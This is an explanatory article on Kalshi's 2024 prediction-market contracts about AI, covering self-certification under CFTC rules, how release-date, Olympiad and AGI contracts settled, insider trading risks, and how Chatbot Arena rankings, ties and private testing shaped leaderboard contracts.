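# Kalshi's AI and technology event contracts of 2024

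## How does a Kalshi contract work, and how did AI questions get onto a regulated exchange?

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Since November 2020 it has held a designated contract market licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and similar contracts. In its first years its members traded on rainfall in New York, Federal Reserve decisions, government shutdowns and pop albums. AI questions first appeared in its filings in 2023. In 2024 Kalshi added contracts on when OpenAI would release its next models and on which company would lead Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes.

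Traders put money behind these contracts, so the prices also serve as forecasts. Anyone can look up, for example, the estimated chance of a new model by December. How far to trust that estimate depends a good deal on details such as fees, betting limits and the exact wording of the terms.

### Prices, payouts and fees

Each contract has a Yes side and a No side, and prices run from 1 cent to 99 cents in one-cent steps. Someone who wants to buy Yes at 40 cents needs a counterparty willing to buy No at 60 cents. The two payments add up to the dollar that the winner will collect. Kalshi matches the orders and does not set the odds, whereas a bookmaker typically does. The CFTC drew this contrast in its proposed rule on event contracts, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). While the market is open, a holder can sell to someone else at the going price instead of waiting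 for the event.

Take a trader who buys 100 Yes contracts at 40 cents. The outlay is $40. If the event happens, the trader collects $100 and is $60 ahead; if it does not, the $40 is gone. Kalshi also charges a fee, which it sets out on its website and not in its contract filings. Its general formula in 2024 was 7% of the price multiplied by one minus the price, for each contract, with the total rounded up to the next cent. Here that gives

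0.07 × 100 × 0.40 × 0.60 = $1.68,

so the real gain is $58.32 and the real loss $41.68. The formula makes the fee largest at 50 cents, where it comes to $1.75 per hundred contracts, and shrinks it towards either end of the price range.

Prices track probabilities because of what traders stand to gain. To someone who believes the event has a chance *q* of happening, a Yes contract is worth *q* dollars on average, so buying it at price *p* brings an expected gain of *q* − *p*. Traders whose *q* is above *p* expect to profit by buying Yes, which pushes the price up, while those whose *q* is below *p* expect to profit by buying No, which pushes it down. The price settles where traders who still have money to commit see nothing more to gain, so people read 40 cents as a chance of roughly 40%. The CFTC takes the same view of event contract prices and cites work by Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz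 and Jonathan Wright on Kalshi's macroeconomic markets in support. Their evidence concerns contracts on the economy, though, and may not carry over to contracts on language models.

Even in a busy market, the price only roughly matches the probability. With the fee included, the trader in the example breaks even only if the true chance of Yes is at least 41.68%. Someone who bought No at 60 cents and paid the same fee would need that chance to be 38.32% or lower. If the true chance is between those two figures, nobody can profit by correcting the price. Prices on distant long shots can also be a few cents too high, because someone who is almost certain that an event won't happen within a year may still decline to pay 97 cents now for a dollar then, when the money could earn interest elsewhere.

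Three other platforms host forecasts on AI. Forecasters bet play money on Manifold and cryptocurrency on Polymarket. On Metaculus, they enter a probability directly and stake their reputation through a public track record, and some tournaments offer cash prizes.

### Self-certification

Kalshi needed no special permission to move into AI. The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, defines "commodity" so broadly that, by the CFTC's own account, it excludes almost nothing except onions and box-office receipts. Since 2010 the CFTC's exclusive authority has also covered swaps, a class of derivatives that includes payments that depend on an event with a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A federal law restricting language models plainly has such a consequence, and the release of a new OpenAI model very probably does. Only a designated contract market can offer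 swaps of this kind to the general public, and Kalshi already was one.

What remained was paperwork. Before 2000 an exchange had to get the CFTC's approval for each new contract. Congress then added a second route, self-certification, in which the exchange itself states that the contract is lawful and goes ahead. CFTC Regulation 40.2 governs the procedure, and Kalshi's *Will Congress pass legislation limiting large language models by &lt;date&gt;?* (2024), a filing dated 30 April 2024, goes through it in order:

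1. **The letter.** Xavier Sottile, Kalshi's head of markets, wrote to the secretary of the CFTC that Kalshi was self-certifying the contract, and named the one element it had left blank, the target date.
2. **The explanation.** Kalshi gave a short public account of the contract. It noted that Congress had held several hearings on AI and that many legislators were interested in limiting models such as OpenAI's GPT series, then set out the price range, the payout and the betting limit.
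3. **The certification.** Sottile certified that the contract complied with the Act and the CFTC's regulations, and that Kalshi had posted the public parts of the filing on its website.
4. **The public terms.** Appendix A holds the binding rules of the contract.
5. **The confidential appendices.** Appendices B, C and D cover further considerations, the source for settlement, and compliance with the core principles, the statutory standards that every such exchange must meet. Kalshi also placed here its analysis of the contract's economic purpose: what risks it could help people offset, and whether its price could be useful in pricing other things.
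6. **The listing.** Once the certification is in, an exchange can open the contract for trading on the next business day.

The CFTC does not approve the contract at any point in this sequence. Exchanges that want the agency's approval can request it through a separate, voluntary procedure. According to an archived CFTC web page, the exchange takes primary responsibility for keeping a self-certified contract within the law, and the agency relies on oversight, including market surveillance, reviews of contract terms and enforcement. The CFTC had licensed Kalshi as an exchange, but Kalshi self-certified its language-model contract, so it would be wrong to call the contract "CFTC-approved".

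The CFTC still has some ways to stop a contract. It can suspend a listing while it pursues a case for false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms, and it can bring an enforcement action if it thinks the exchange has breached its duties, for instance by listing a contract that is too easy to manipulate. It also has a power specific to event contracts, which it used against Kalshi in the election dispute described below. The CFTC's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024) later revised the filing procedure, but the changes took effect only on 9 December 2024, more than seven months after the language-model filing.

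### What the April 2024 terms count as Yes

Traders need to read Appendix A, which sets out the contract's terms. The title uses the word "pass," but a bill counts only if it has become law by the target date. Congress.gov is the record, and the Library of Congress is the official source. A bill that both houses passed but the president successfully vetoed would leave the contract at No.

Kalshi defined a qualifying law broadly. A law would count if it banned the creation of large language models or limited how developers train them, for example by capping the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or closing off data that developers could previously use. So would a law that banned the models from certain uses, such as dealing with customers or acting on the web, or one that restricted importing or exporting them to or from the US. Kalshi's most detailed rules covered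 exports. A blanket ban on exports to one country would not count, but a ban aimed at AI software would if it was known to cover language models. A bill that reclassified such software so that existing export bans applied to it would also count.

Taken literally, this means that a single clause in a large defence bill could make the contract pay Yes by barring language models from one application, though few people would describe that bill as legislation limiting large language models. A trader who relied on the headline could reasonably arrive at a quite different price from one who relied on Appendix A, and only the second would be pricing the terms on which Kalshi had promised to pay.

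Under the terms, the contract expires at the first 10:00 a.m. Eastern time after a qualifying event, or at 10:00 a.m. once the data for the target date are available. It settles no later than the next day unless the outcome is under review, and Kalshi can start a review at its sole discretion. The filing leaves the date blank, so Kalshi can open one market for the end of the year and another for the following summer without certifying the contract again.

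### The $25,000 limit and its replacement

Kalshi capped the amount each member could lose at $25,000 per strike. A strike is one version of the contract, such as the version for one target date. A member could therefore buy up to 62,500 Yes contracts at 40 cents each, or 500,000 at 5 cents each, before fees.

A cap of this size makes it harder for one rich trader to distort a price, but it also stops a well-informed trader from fully correcting one. In a filing of 14 November 2024, Kalshi (2024) replaced the limits on a long list of contracts, including the language-model legislation contract and several others on AI, with "position accountability levels" of 25,000 contracts per strike for each member. The change was to take effect no earlier than 27 November. Kalshi argued that it would help keep prices "undistorted by position limits", and noted that other event contract exchanges already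 worked this way. Market makers, the firms that commit to quoting prices continuously, could have higher levels.

The two figures measure different things. At 40 cents, 25,000 contracts cost $10,000, and even at 99 cents they cost $24,750, so the new threshold is always below the old cap in dollars. However, members could not exceed the old cap, whereas they can go past the new threshold unless Kalshi, which monitors large positions, imposes a limit. AI prices formed under a hard cap for nearly all of 2024, which matters when comparing them with later Kalshi prices.

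### The election dispute and the CFTC's later rules

Kalshi's election contracts met much more regulatory resistance. In September 2023, the CFTC disapproved Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress because it said they involved gaming and activity unlawful under state law. Kalshi could list them only in the autumn of 2024, after a federal court ruled in its favour and an appeals court declined to block them. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of administration, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

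Congress created the power at issue there for event contracts in 2010. It allows the CFTC to prohibit a contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or something similar that the agency has identified by rule. A question about a model's release date or leaderboard rank involves none of these on its face, which probably explains much of why AI contracts could be listed through the ordinary process while election contracts led to litigation.

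The CFTC has since revisited both the certification paperwork and its power to prohibit contracts. On 24 July 2026, its Division of Market Oversight issued an advisory against broad, template-style certifications. The division objected that exchanges had bundled many variations of a contract, with different settlement sources or methods, into one certification, so staff could not check each variation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts*. Exchanges should stop submitting these certifications but can still certify closely related contracts as a class, according to the announcement reprinted in Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026). The CFTC had made class certification easier in June, when it began to accept one set of documents for several such contracts, as Mondo Visione reported.

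The advisory is staff guidance on an existing regulation, not a new rule. It does not seem to be aimed at Kalshi's April 2024 filing, because only the date varies and every version settles from the same source. It is less clear whether it is aimed at a template that also leaves the company blank, because the evidence for settlement could then come from a different source for each version.

In June 2024, during Kalshi's run of AI filings, the CFTC proposed a rule on its power to prohibit event contracts. It withdrew the proposal in February 2026 and published a replacement friendlier to the industry on 12 June 2026. There the CFTC described event contracts as a source of useful information and said that its power to prohibit them should have "only a limited application". The agency approved a final version on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event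 Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule will take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). Under the new test, the CFTC first decides whether a contract involves one of the listed activities, and only then weighs benefits such as hedging against risks such as manipulation and inside information. A separate proposal on the CFTC's claim that it, rather than the states, has exclusive authority over event contracts has been pending since October, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

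Most AI contracts should fall outside that test at its first step. The older duty to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation still applies, and it is harder to meet than the test when a company's staff may know the answer weeks ahead.

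## Which AI contracts did Kalshi list, and how did those on release dates settle?

Kalshi's AI contracts go back to at least 11 April 2023, when it certified one on when GPT-5 would be released, according to the CFTC's register entry *Will GPT-5 be released by date?* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4 four weeks earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) also dates the start of Kalshi's AI trading to 2023. A contract on the number of parameters in GPT-4 may be older. It appears undated in a list that Kalshi filed in November 2024, but it would have made most sense around GPT-4's launch, when people were guessing at the number, which OpenAI did not disclose.

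### The filings of 2024

Most of the dates below come from the CFTC's register. The dates for GPT-4.5 and the presidential debates come from Kalshi's letters, *Will GPT-4.5 be released by &lt;date&gt;?* (2024) and *Will AI be a major topic at the 2024 U.S. presidential debates?* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | OpenAI claims to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) | CFTC |
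| 22 January | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | Kalshi |
| 9 February | A Chinese company has the top-ranked language model | CFTC |
| 26 March | An AI wins gold at the International Math Olympiad | CFTC |
| 27 March | AI is a major topic at the presidential debates | Kalshi |
| 30 April | Congress limits large language models | Kalshi's letter |
| 16 May | A Chinese company's model outranks Google's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's | CFTC |
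| 18 October | A frontier open-source model appears | CFTC |
| 1 November | Sam Altman reportedly receives equity in OpenAI | CFTC |
| 18 December | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 before GPT-5 | CFTC |
| 19 December | The price of ChatGPT Plus or Pro goes up | CFTC |

Kalshi filed more leaderboard contracts in March and November. It also continued its release series. According to the CFTC, it certified a GPT-6 contract on 28 March 2025, more than four months before GPT-5 came out.

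The contracts' titles only loosely describe their terms. AI counted as a "major topic" at the debates if speakers at one presidential debate used words from a set list three times in total. The list included "neural networks" and the name of any AI model or any company focused mainly on AI, such as OpenAI but not Microsoft.

The closest thing to an inventory of Kalshi's AI contracts is the list attached to its November 2024 filing on position limits. About thirty of the templates on it concern AI. About eight are about rankings, mostly which company's model would lead Chatbot Arena and by how many points. About as many concern company affairs, nearly all at OpenAI: who would run it, who would sit on its board, and whether it would become a for-profit company. Others cover law and politics, including lawsuits against OpenAI by Elon Musk and *The New York Times*, a Californian bill to require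 a kill switch in some models, and the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. Four templates are about releases. Three cover GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, and the fourth is a general template with the organisation left blank.

The remaining AI contracts, roughly five, are about what AI systems are or can do. They cover GPT-4's parameter count, the AGI claim, the open-source frontier model, Olympiad gold, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029. Only the last two depend on a model passing a named test. The list also includes technology contracts outside AI, such as those on SpaceX's Starship rocket, Neuralink's brain implants and Apple's Vision Pro headset.

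These are templates that Kalshi had filed, and some may never have had a market. InGame reported that Kalshi later certified a contract on the transfer portal in college sports, apparently with no immediate plan to offer it.

### GPT-4.5, or something like it

For the GPT-4.5 contract, Kalshi chose OpenAI's press releases and communications as the evidence. A beta version or one open only to paying users would count as a release. A model named GPT-5 would not count, and if OpenAI released one first, trading would stop and the contract would settle at No.

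Kalshi's contract would also settle as Yes for a model with a different name if it followed GPT-4 in the same sense as GPT-3.5 had followed GPT-3, so traders could not rely on the name alone.

This clause changes what the price measures. Suppose a trader saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would release a model called GPT-4.5 by the deadline, and a 30% chance that it would instead release a differently named model that arguably qualified. If Kalshi was as likely as not to accept the second kind, a Yes contract was worth

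0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = $0.25,

and more than half of that value came from a guess about Kalshi's judgement.

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio. Kalshi had a market open on whether GPT-4.5 would be released by 30 June, and it decided that GPT-4o qualified, so the answer for the second quarter was Yes. Kalshi explained its decision in the market's rules, on the page *GPT-4.5 released in Q2 2024?* It said that OpenAI treated GPT-4o as its flagship and as a new class of model, much as GPT-3.5 had started its own class. It also said that GPT-4o was a general model rather than a niche one, had its own training data, worked with more than text and, by OpenAI's account, generated text twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Kalshi added that the public could use the model, although some features were not ready yet.

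The argument that this was a new class of model is reasonable. The argument from speed is weaker, because Kalshi had ruled out mere iterations such as OpenAI's Turbo models, which were also marketed as faster and cheaper. Someone who bought No because OpenAI had released nothing called GPT-4.5 had read the headline and one-line summary correctly but missed the clause that determined the settlement.

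A harder case followed in September, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It too started a new class, but OpenAI restarted its numbering for o1 and kept GPT-4o as its everyday model, and the preview could not browse the web or read uploaded files. Had GPT-4o not come first, Kalshi could have defended either answer. In November 2024, Kalshi amended its rulebook to cover some unclear outcomes. If missing data or another contingency made it impossible to tell whether an event had met the criterion, the exchange would divide the money fairly between the two sides.

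OpenAI released a model named GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, more than nine months after GPT-4o, which Kalshi had accepted in its place. The release was a research preview for subscribers to the $200-a-month plan, which would have been enough under the January 2024 terms. By then Kalshi had certified its December contract on whether a model "called" GPT-4.5 would come out before one "called" GPT-5. Kalshi appears to have chosen that wording because of its experience with GPT-4o. The answer was Yes, since GPT-5 was not released until 7 August 2025.

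### GPT-5 and the importance of the name

Kalshi had taken the opposite approach with GPT-5. The terms, as reproduced in Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?*, required OpenAI to announce the creation of a model named GPT-5. A "spiritual successor" under another name would not do, and Kalshi gave "GPT-4.9999" as an example of a name that would fail. (Polymarket's version did have a successor clause.)

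Kalshi described the event that would settle its GPT-5 market in four ways. It used "released" in the filing's title, "revealed" in the market's headline and "created" in the summary, while the binding criterion was that OpenAI had "announced the creation" of the model. A company can announce a model months before anyone can use it, so these wordings could have produced different outcomes, but they did not. OpenAI neither announced nor released GPT-5 in 2024, so the "before 2025" market settled at No. The August 2025 launch met all four wordings for any version with a later deadline that was still open.

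It is unclear how much an early GPT-5 would have revealed about progress. When the model came out, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* observed that people had used the name since 2023 as shorthand for the next leap in capability. The newsletter judged GPT-5 state of the art in most respects, but not a step change even over OpenAI's own recent models. OpenAI had released its advances in the intervening year under other names, such as o1, and none of those releases could make the contract settle as Yes.

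### Olympiad gold that did not count

The Olympiad contract had a similar gap between its title and its terms, with more at stake. Its title was about whether an AI would "get gold" at the International Math Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The binding terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, were narrower and required someone to win either the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), which the trading firm XTX Markets funds. Both competitions require the winning system to be public, but the leading AI companies keep their best models closed.

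At the 2024 International Math Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver level by solving four of the six problems. People first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. OpenAI announced a gold-level result on 19 July 2025. Its model worked under the same conditions as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Willison reported that Google DeepMind followed with its own gold-level result on 21 July, using a single model that also kept to the time limit and used no tools.

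In Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which had a deadline at the end of 2025, Yes cost about 30 cents that spring, on a volume of $88,019. Nobody won either prize by the deadline, so under the binding terms the market should have settled at No. Polymarket had a contract that relied on the same two competitions, and Struct, which tracks Polymarket trades, lists late sales of Yes at a tenth of a cent. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only a gold, however, and its mathematics question resolved Yes.

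So a trader could have correctly predicted that the breakthrough would come in July 2025 and still lost money. Kalshi's 30 cents was the price of a contract on a prize that only open systems could win, so it didn't measure the odds of gold-level mathematics by the end of the year.

The AGI contract depended even more directly on a company's statement. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but researchers have no agreed test for it. Kalshi avoided that problem by basing the contract on whether OpenAI would claim to have achieved AGI. OpenAI made no such official claim in 2024, so a version with a deadline at the end of that year resolves to No. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to be careful with the word, because its licence to Microsoft at the time excluded AGI. The price therefore reflected both the odds of a technical advance and the odds that OpenAI's leaders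 would want to declare one.

### Trading by people who know the date

When a contract depends on a company's announcement, the company's staff can know the outcome before anyone else. An OpenAI employee may know a model's launch date weeks ahead, and a few employees choose the date or the name. The contract on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 depended on what OpenAI called its models, so a trader who knew the planned name and launch date would have needed no other information.

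Kalshi's rules forbid trading on material non-public information. In February 2026 it announced a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine for a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success. An engineer who has seen the launch calendar is in much the same position as an editor who has seen the video, though this case did not involve AI.

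The CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on such trading on 25 February 2026. The division holds that bans on abusive trading apply to event contracts on licensed exchanges, and that both the exchange and the CFTC enforce them (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). The main federal rule, Regulation 180.1, prohibits deceptive and manipulative schemes. It can apply to employees who breach a duty of confidentiality by trading on their employer's secrets.

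The documented AI cases involve Polymarket. In December 2025, a few accounts there bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious, but a lucky or attentive outsider could have placed the same bets. The evidence is stronger in a second case, which *Wired* first reported in February 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* says OpenAI fired an employee who, according to its executive Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

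Some people think exchanges should welcome traders with inside knowledge. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* recounts that prediction markets have courted them on the ground that their bets add "signal". An employee who knows that a launch is two days away will buy Yes at any price below a dollar, less fees, and everyone else can infer from the rising price that a launch is likely. The benefit to forecasting may be small, though, because the suspicious December bets came in the week of the launch and so gave only a few days' notice.

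Other traders pay for that notice through their losses to insiders. A market maker who thinks a launch has a 40% chance might offer to buy Yes at 38 cents and sell it at 42. If an insider buys 1,000 contracts at 42 cents and the launch happens, the market maker loses $580. At a profit of 2 cents per contract on ordinary trades, the market maker would need to trade 29,000 contracts to recover that loss. The GPT-4.5 market for the second quarter of 2024 had a total volume of $19,128. In a market of that size, a market maker who suspects insiders has good reason to quote worse prices or stay away.

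*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O’Hara, 2026) measured this cost across 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Informed trading moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad-based ones, and a contract on one company's next model is presumably single-name. But the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider in single-name markets, and market makers earned twice as much per contract. Bartlett and O’Hara attribute this to ordinary traders, who bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settle at No, and whose losses cover what the market makers lose to insiders.

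## How did the contracts on the top-ranked AI model work, and what did they measure?

Kalshi settled its leaderboard contracts by checking a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time. Nobody had to judge, as with the release contracts, whether a new model was a true successor to an old one. But traders did have to understand how Chatbot Arena ranks models, and in particular how two models can share first place.

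### From votes to ranks

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that by January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

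Ranking models by the share of votes they win would flatter those that mostly met weak opponents. The operators instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor one number and picks the numbers that best explain all the votes together. Two models that have never met can still be compared through the opponents they share. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a lead of *d* points wins a vote with probability

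1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 20-point lead gives the higher-rated model about a 53% chance of winning a vote, leaving ties aside, so users would still prefer the lower-rated model in about 47 of every 100 votes. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

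Each score rests on a limited number of votes, so it has a margin of error, and the leaderboard shows a range around it. A model's place in the column called Rank (UB), for "upper bound", is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. Here is how that works for three invented models:

| Model | Score | Range | Models wholly above it | Rank (UB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1255 | 1250–1260 | None | 1 |
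| B | 1248 | 1244–1252 | None | 1 |
| C | 1240 | 1235–1245 | A | 2 |

A scores seven points more than B, but their ranges overlap, since A's starts at 1250 and B's ends at 1252, so they share first place. More votes would narrow both ranges and might separate the two, even if neither model changed.

Chiang and colleagues designed this ranking so that it would be very unlikely to place any model too low. This is fair to a new model with few votes, but awkward for a contract that must have a single winner. The rule is also stricter than an ordinary significance test. With margins of five points either way, two ranges stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than ten points, while a direct test of the difference would require a gap of about seven, assuming independent errors.

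### What each contract paid on

Kalshi certified its first two leaderboard contracts of the year on 9 February 2024. One was on whether a Chinese company would have a top-ranked model before a given date. The other, listed in the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), was on whether a named organisation's model would "not be the top ranked LLM" (large language model) before a given date. Going by the titles, either contract could pay out at any point up to the deadline, so someone betting against the leader needed it to lose the top rank only once.

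The main contract came on 13 March. According to the CFTC, it was on which organisation would have the top-ranked model on a given date. At most one company can win it, and a company that leads for eleven months can still lose if another overtakes it on the last morning. Kalshi's *TOPAI* sets out another version, which pays if the organisation ranks first on any day before the deadline. Several companies can win that version in turn, so their prices can add up to well over a dollar.

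Whether a contract depended on the ranking on a single day or on any day mattered a good deal in late 2024, because the lead changed quickly. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November, an updated GPT-4o from OpenAI took it on the 20th, and another Gemini took it back on the 21st, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Knowing the leader on one of those days was little help in predicting the leader a week later.

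In May, Kalshi set an easier target for Chinese developers. The contract pays if an organisation founded or based in the People's Republic of China has a model that ranks above the best from "Anthropic, OpenAI, or Google". This could mean all three companies or any one of them, but Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) of 16 May elsewhere uses the phrase "either Anthropic, OpenAI, or Google", which suggests that overtaking the lowest-ranked of the three is enough.

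Kalshi specified that the May contract used rankings, "not Elo score", but one model can rank above another without being clearly better. In the table above, B ranks ahead of C although their ranges overlap. If B were Alibaba's model and C were Google's best, the contract would pay on their difference in rank even though the votes had not clearly shown which was better.

The November contract pays according to the gap in Arena score between OpenAI's best model and Google's, rather than their ranks. Kalshi could set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 10,000 points and have the contract pay if the gap was above it, below it or between two values. A price of 30 cents on "above 20 points" would imply roughly a 30% chance that Arena users would prefer one company's best model to the other's more than 53% of the time. A rank contract can't give this information, because it pays the same whether the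 top model leads by 15 points or 150.

A contract on whether the gap in scores will exceed 20 points can resolve differently at 21 points than at 19, even when the margin of error is several points. The terms in Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) of 1 November also do not make clear which company's score is subtracted from the other's. If Google led by 25 points, "OpenAI minus Google" would be −25, which is below every threshold Kalshi could set. Kalshi probably meant the size of the gap regardless of who was ahead, since the thresholds start at zero, but the terms do not state this. The order of subtraction mattered because first place changed hands three times in the month the contract opened.

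Kalshi extended the format in two other contracts. *AISPIKE* pays if a model reaches a set score before a deadline, and it can cover a specific model, any model, any non-proprietary model, or any model from a given country. According to the CFTC, Kalshi certified a contract on 18 December 2024 on whether Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had not yet released, would "ever" rank as the top model. Grok 3 reached first place two months later.

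### A question with an answer in six days

On 10 February 2024, the day after the first two filings, Kalshi opened a market on whether a Chinese model would rank in the top ten before 31 December. It closed on 16 February, after Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had made the top ten and traders had exchanged only $2,194, according to Kalshi's *Chinese LLM ranked in the top ten in 2024?* (2024). The page lists the payout date as 31 December, so the winners apparently waited more than ten months for their money.

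Kalshi introduced the market by noting that American companies dominated the field, and asked whether a Chinese model would "break into" the top ten that year. A market is most useful when informed people disagree about the answer or new evidence can change their minds over time, and this one left six days for either. Shared ranks can make such a target even easier to reach, because more than ten models can rank tenth or better.

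The timing suggests that Kalshi listed the market under the 9 February contract on a "top-ranked" Chinese model. If so, "top-ranked" meant the top ten in that contract and first place in the March one. First place was the harder target. Robinhood's page *Best AI at the end of 2025*, which offers the year-end contract to the brokerage's customers, also lists a market on whether a Chinese model would reach number one that year.

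### Ties

On 14 March 2024, within a day of Kalshi certifying its main contract, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were all ranked first. Under the contract's terms, an organisation whose model "is tied with another LLM" did not meet the criterion. Read literally, this rule would have denied OpenAI a win even if only its own two models were tied.

That evening Kalshi clarified that the contract used the rank column, not the Arena score. The Manifold page *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2024?* reproduces the clarification. If models from one company tied for first, that company's contract would settle as Yes. If models from different companies tied for first, all of those companies' contracts would settle as No. For example, if GPT-4 and Claude 3 shared first place on the target date, both OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's would pay nothing.

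This makes the prices easy to misread. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Google and OpenAI will share first place on the target date, a 30% chance that Google will hold it alone and a 20% chance that OpenAI will. Google's contract is then worth 30 cents and OpenAI's 20 cents. Google has an 80% chance of being at least joint first, but someone who read the price as the chance that Google would "have the best AI" would put it at 30%. A trader who bought Yes on both companies would have a 50% chance of losing the whole stake.

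In principle, the prices for all companies should add up to less than a dollar, and the shortfall should be the market's estimate of the chance of a tie. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices distort that estimate. In the year-end 2025 market, where a tie still meant No for everyone, Robinhood at one point showed 88 cents for Gemini, 9 for ChatGPT and 5 for Grok. These add up to 102 cents, so they were presumably asking prices and could not be used to estimate the chance of a tie.

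Kalshi eventually changed its tie-break rule. Under *TOPMODEL*, a contract on a named model, a tie for first place goes to the model with the higher Arena score, then to the one with more votes, then to the one released earlier. The terms mention Gemini-Exp-1206, a model from December 2024, so they cannot be much older than that. An amendment that took effect in April 2025 did not apply to the year-end 2025 market, but the newer tie-break appears in Solflare's *Best AI in Mar 2026?* and, for a weekly contract that July, in Robinhood's *Best AI this week*.

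The tie-break in effect turned the rank contract into a score contract. The model with the highest score always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no rival's range can lie wholly above its own. Choosing the highest scorer among the models ranked first therefore gives the same winner as ignoring rank altogether. A one-point lead is enough under the new rule, whereas the 2024 rule required a statistically detectable lead. Prices from before and after the change are not directly comparable, even though the markets have nearly the same name.

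### The year-end 2024 market

The rules for Kalshi's market on the top-ranked model at the end of 2024 named the LMSYS leaderboard, and the March clarification referred to the leaderboard's rank column. No public record of how Kalshi settled the market has been found.

Google almost certainly had the highest score, and so at least a share of first place. Gemini-Exp-1206 was first on both 30 December and 5 January, according to a chronology that a commenter compiled from the leaderboard's announcements on the Manifold page *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position*. On Polymarket, whose version used scores, the last trades priced a ChatGPT win at a tenth of a cent, according to Struct's *will chatgpt have the top ai model on december 31*.

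If Google held first place alone, its contract paid Yes. If it tied with OpenAI or any other company, every company's contract settled at No. The chronology describes two Google models as "joint first" in January but has no such note for December, which is weak evidence that Google was alone in first place then. OpenAI's contract should have settled at No in either case, so it is only uncertain whether people who correctly picked Google got paid.

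### Does the top rank measure progress?

Treating first place as a sign of technical progress requires trusting both the votes and the way the leaderboard turns them into scores. There is some reason to trust them. Visitors ask their own questions, so developers cannot train a model on a fixed list of answers. Chiang and colleagues also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

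Singh and colleagues make the most detailed case against the Arena's rankings, drawing on data from 2 million votes that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They mainly object that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March of that year.

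Testing many versions raises the published score even when no version is better than another, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Both scores had margins of about 20 points, so the ranges overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise, but a company free to choose would have published the 1069.

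How much this adds to a score is uncertain. With a margin of error of 20 points, the standard error is about 10, and the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 15 points too high. Real differences between versions add to that. For example, two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In simulations, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, so neither figure deserves much weight. But even 15 points could decide first place when a contract breaks ties by score.

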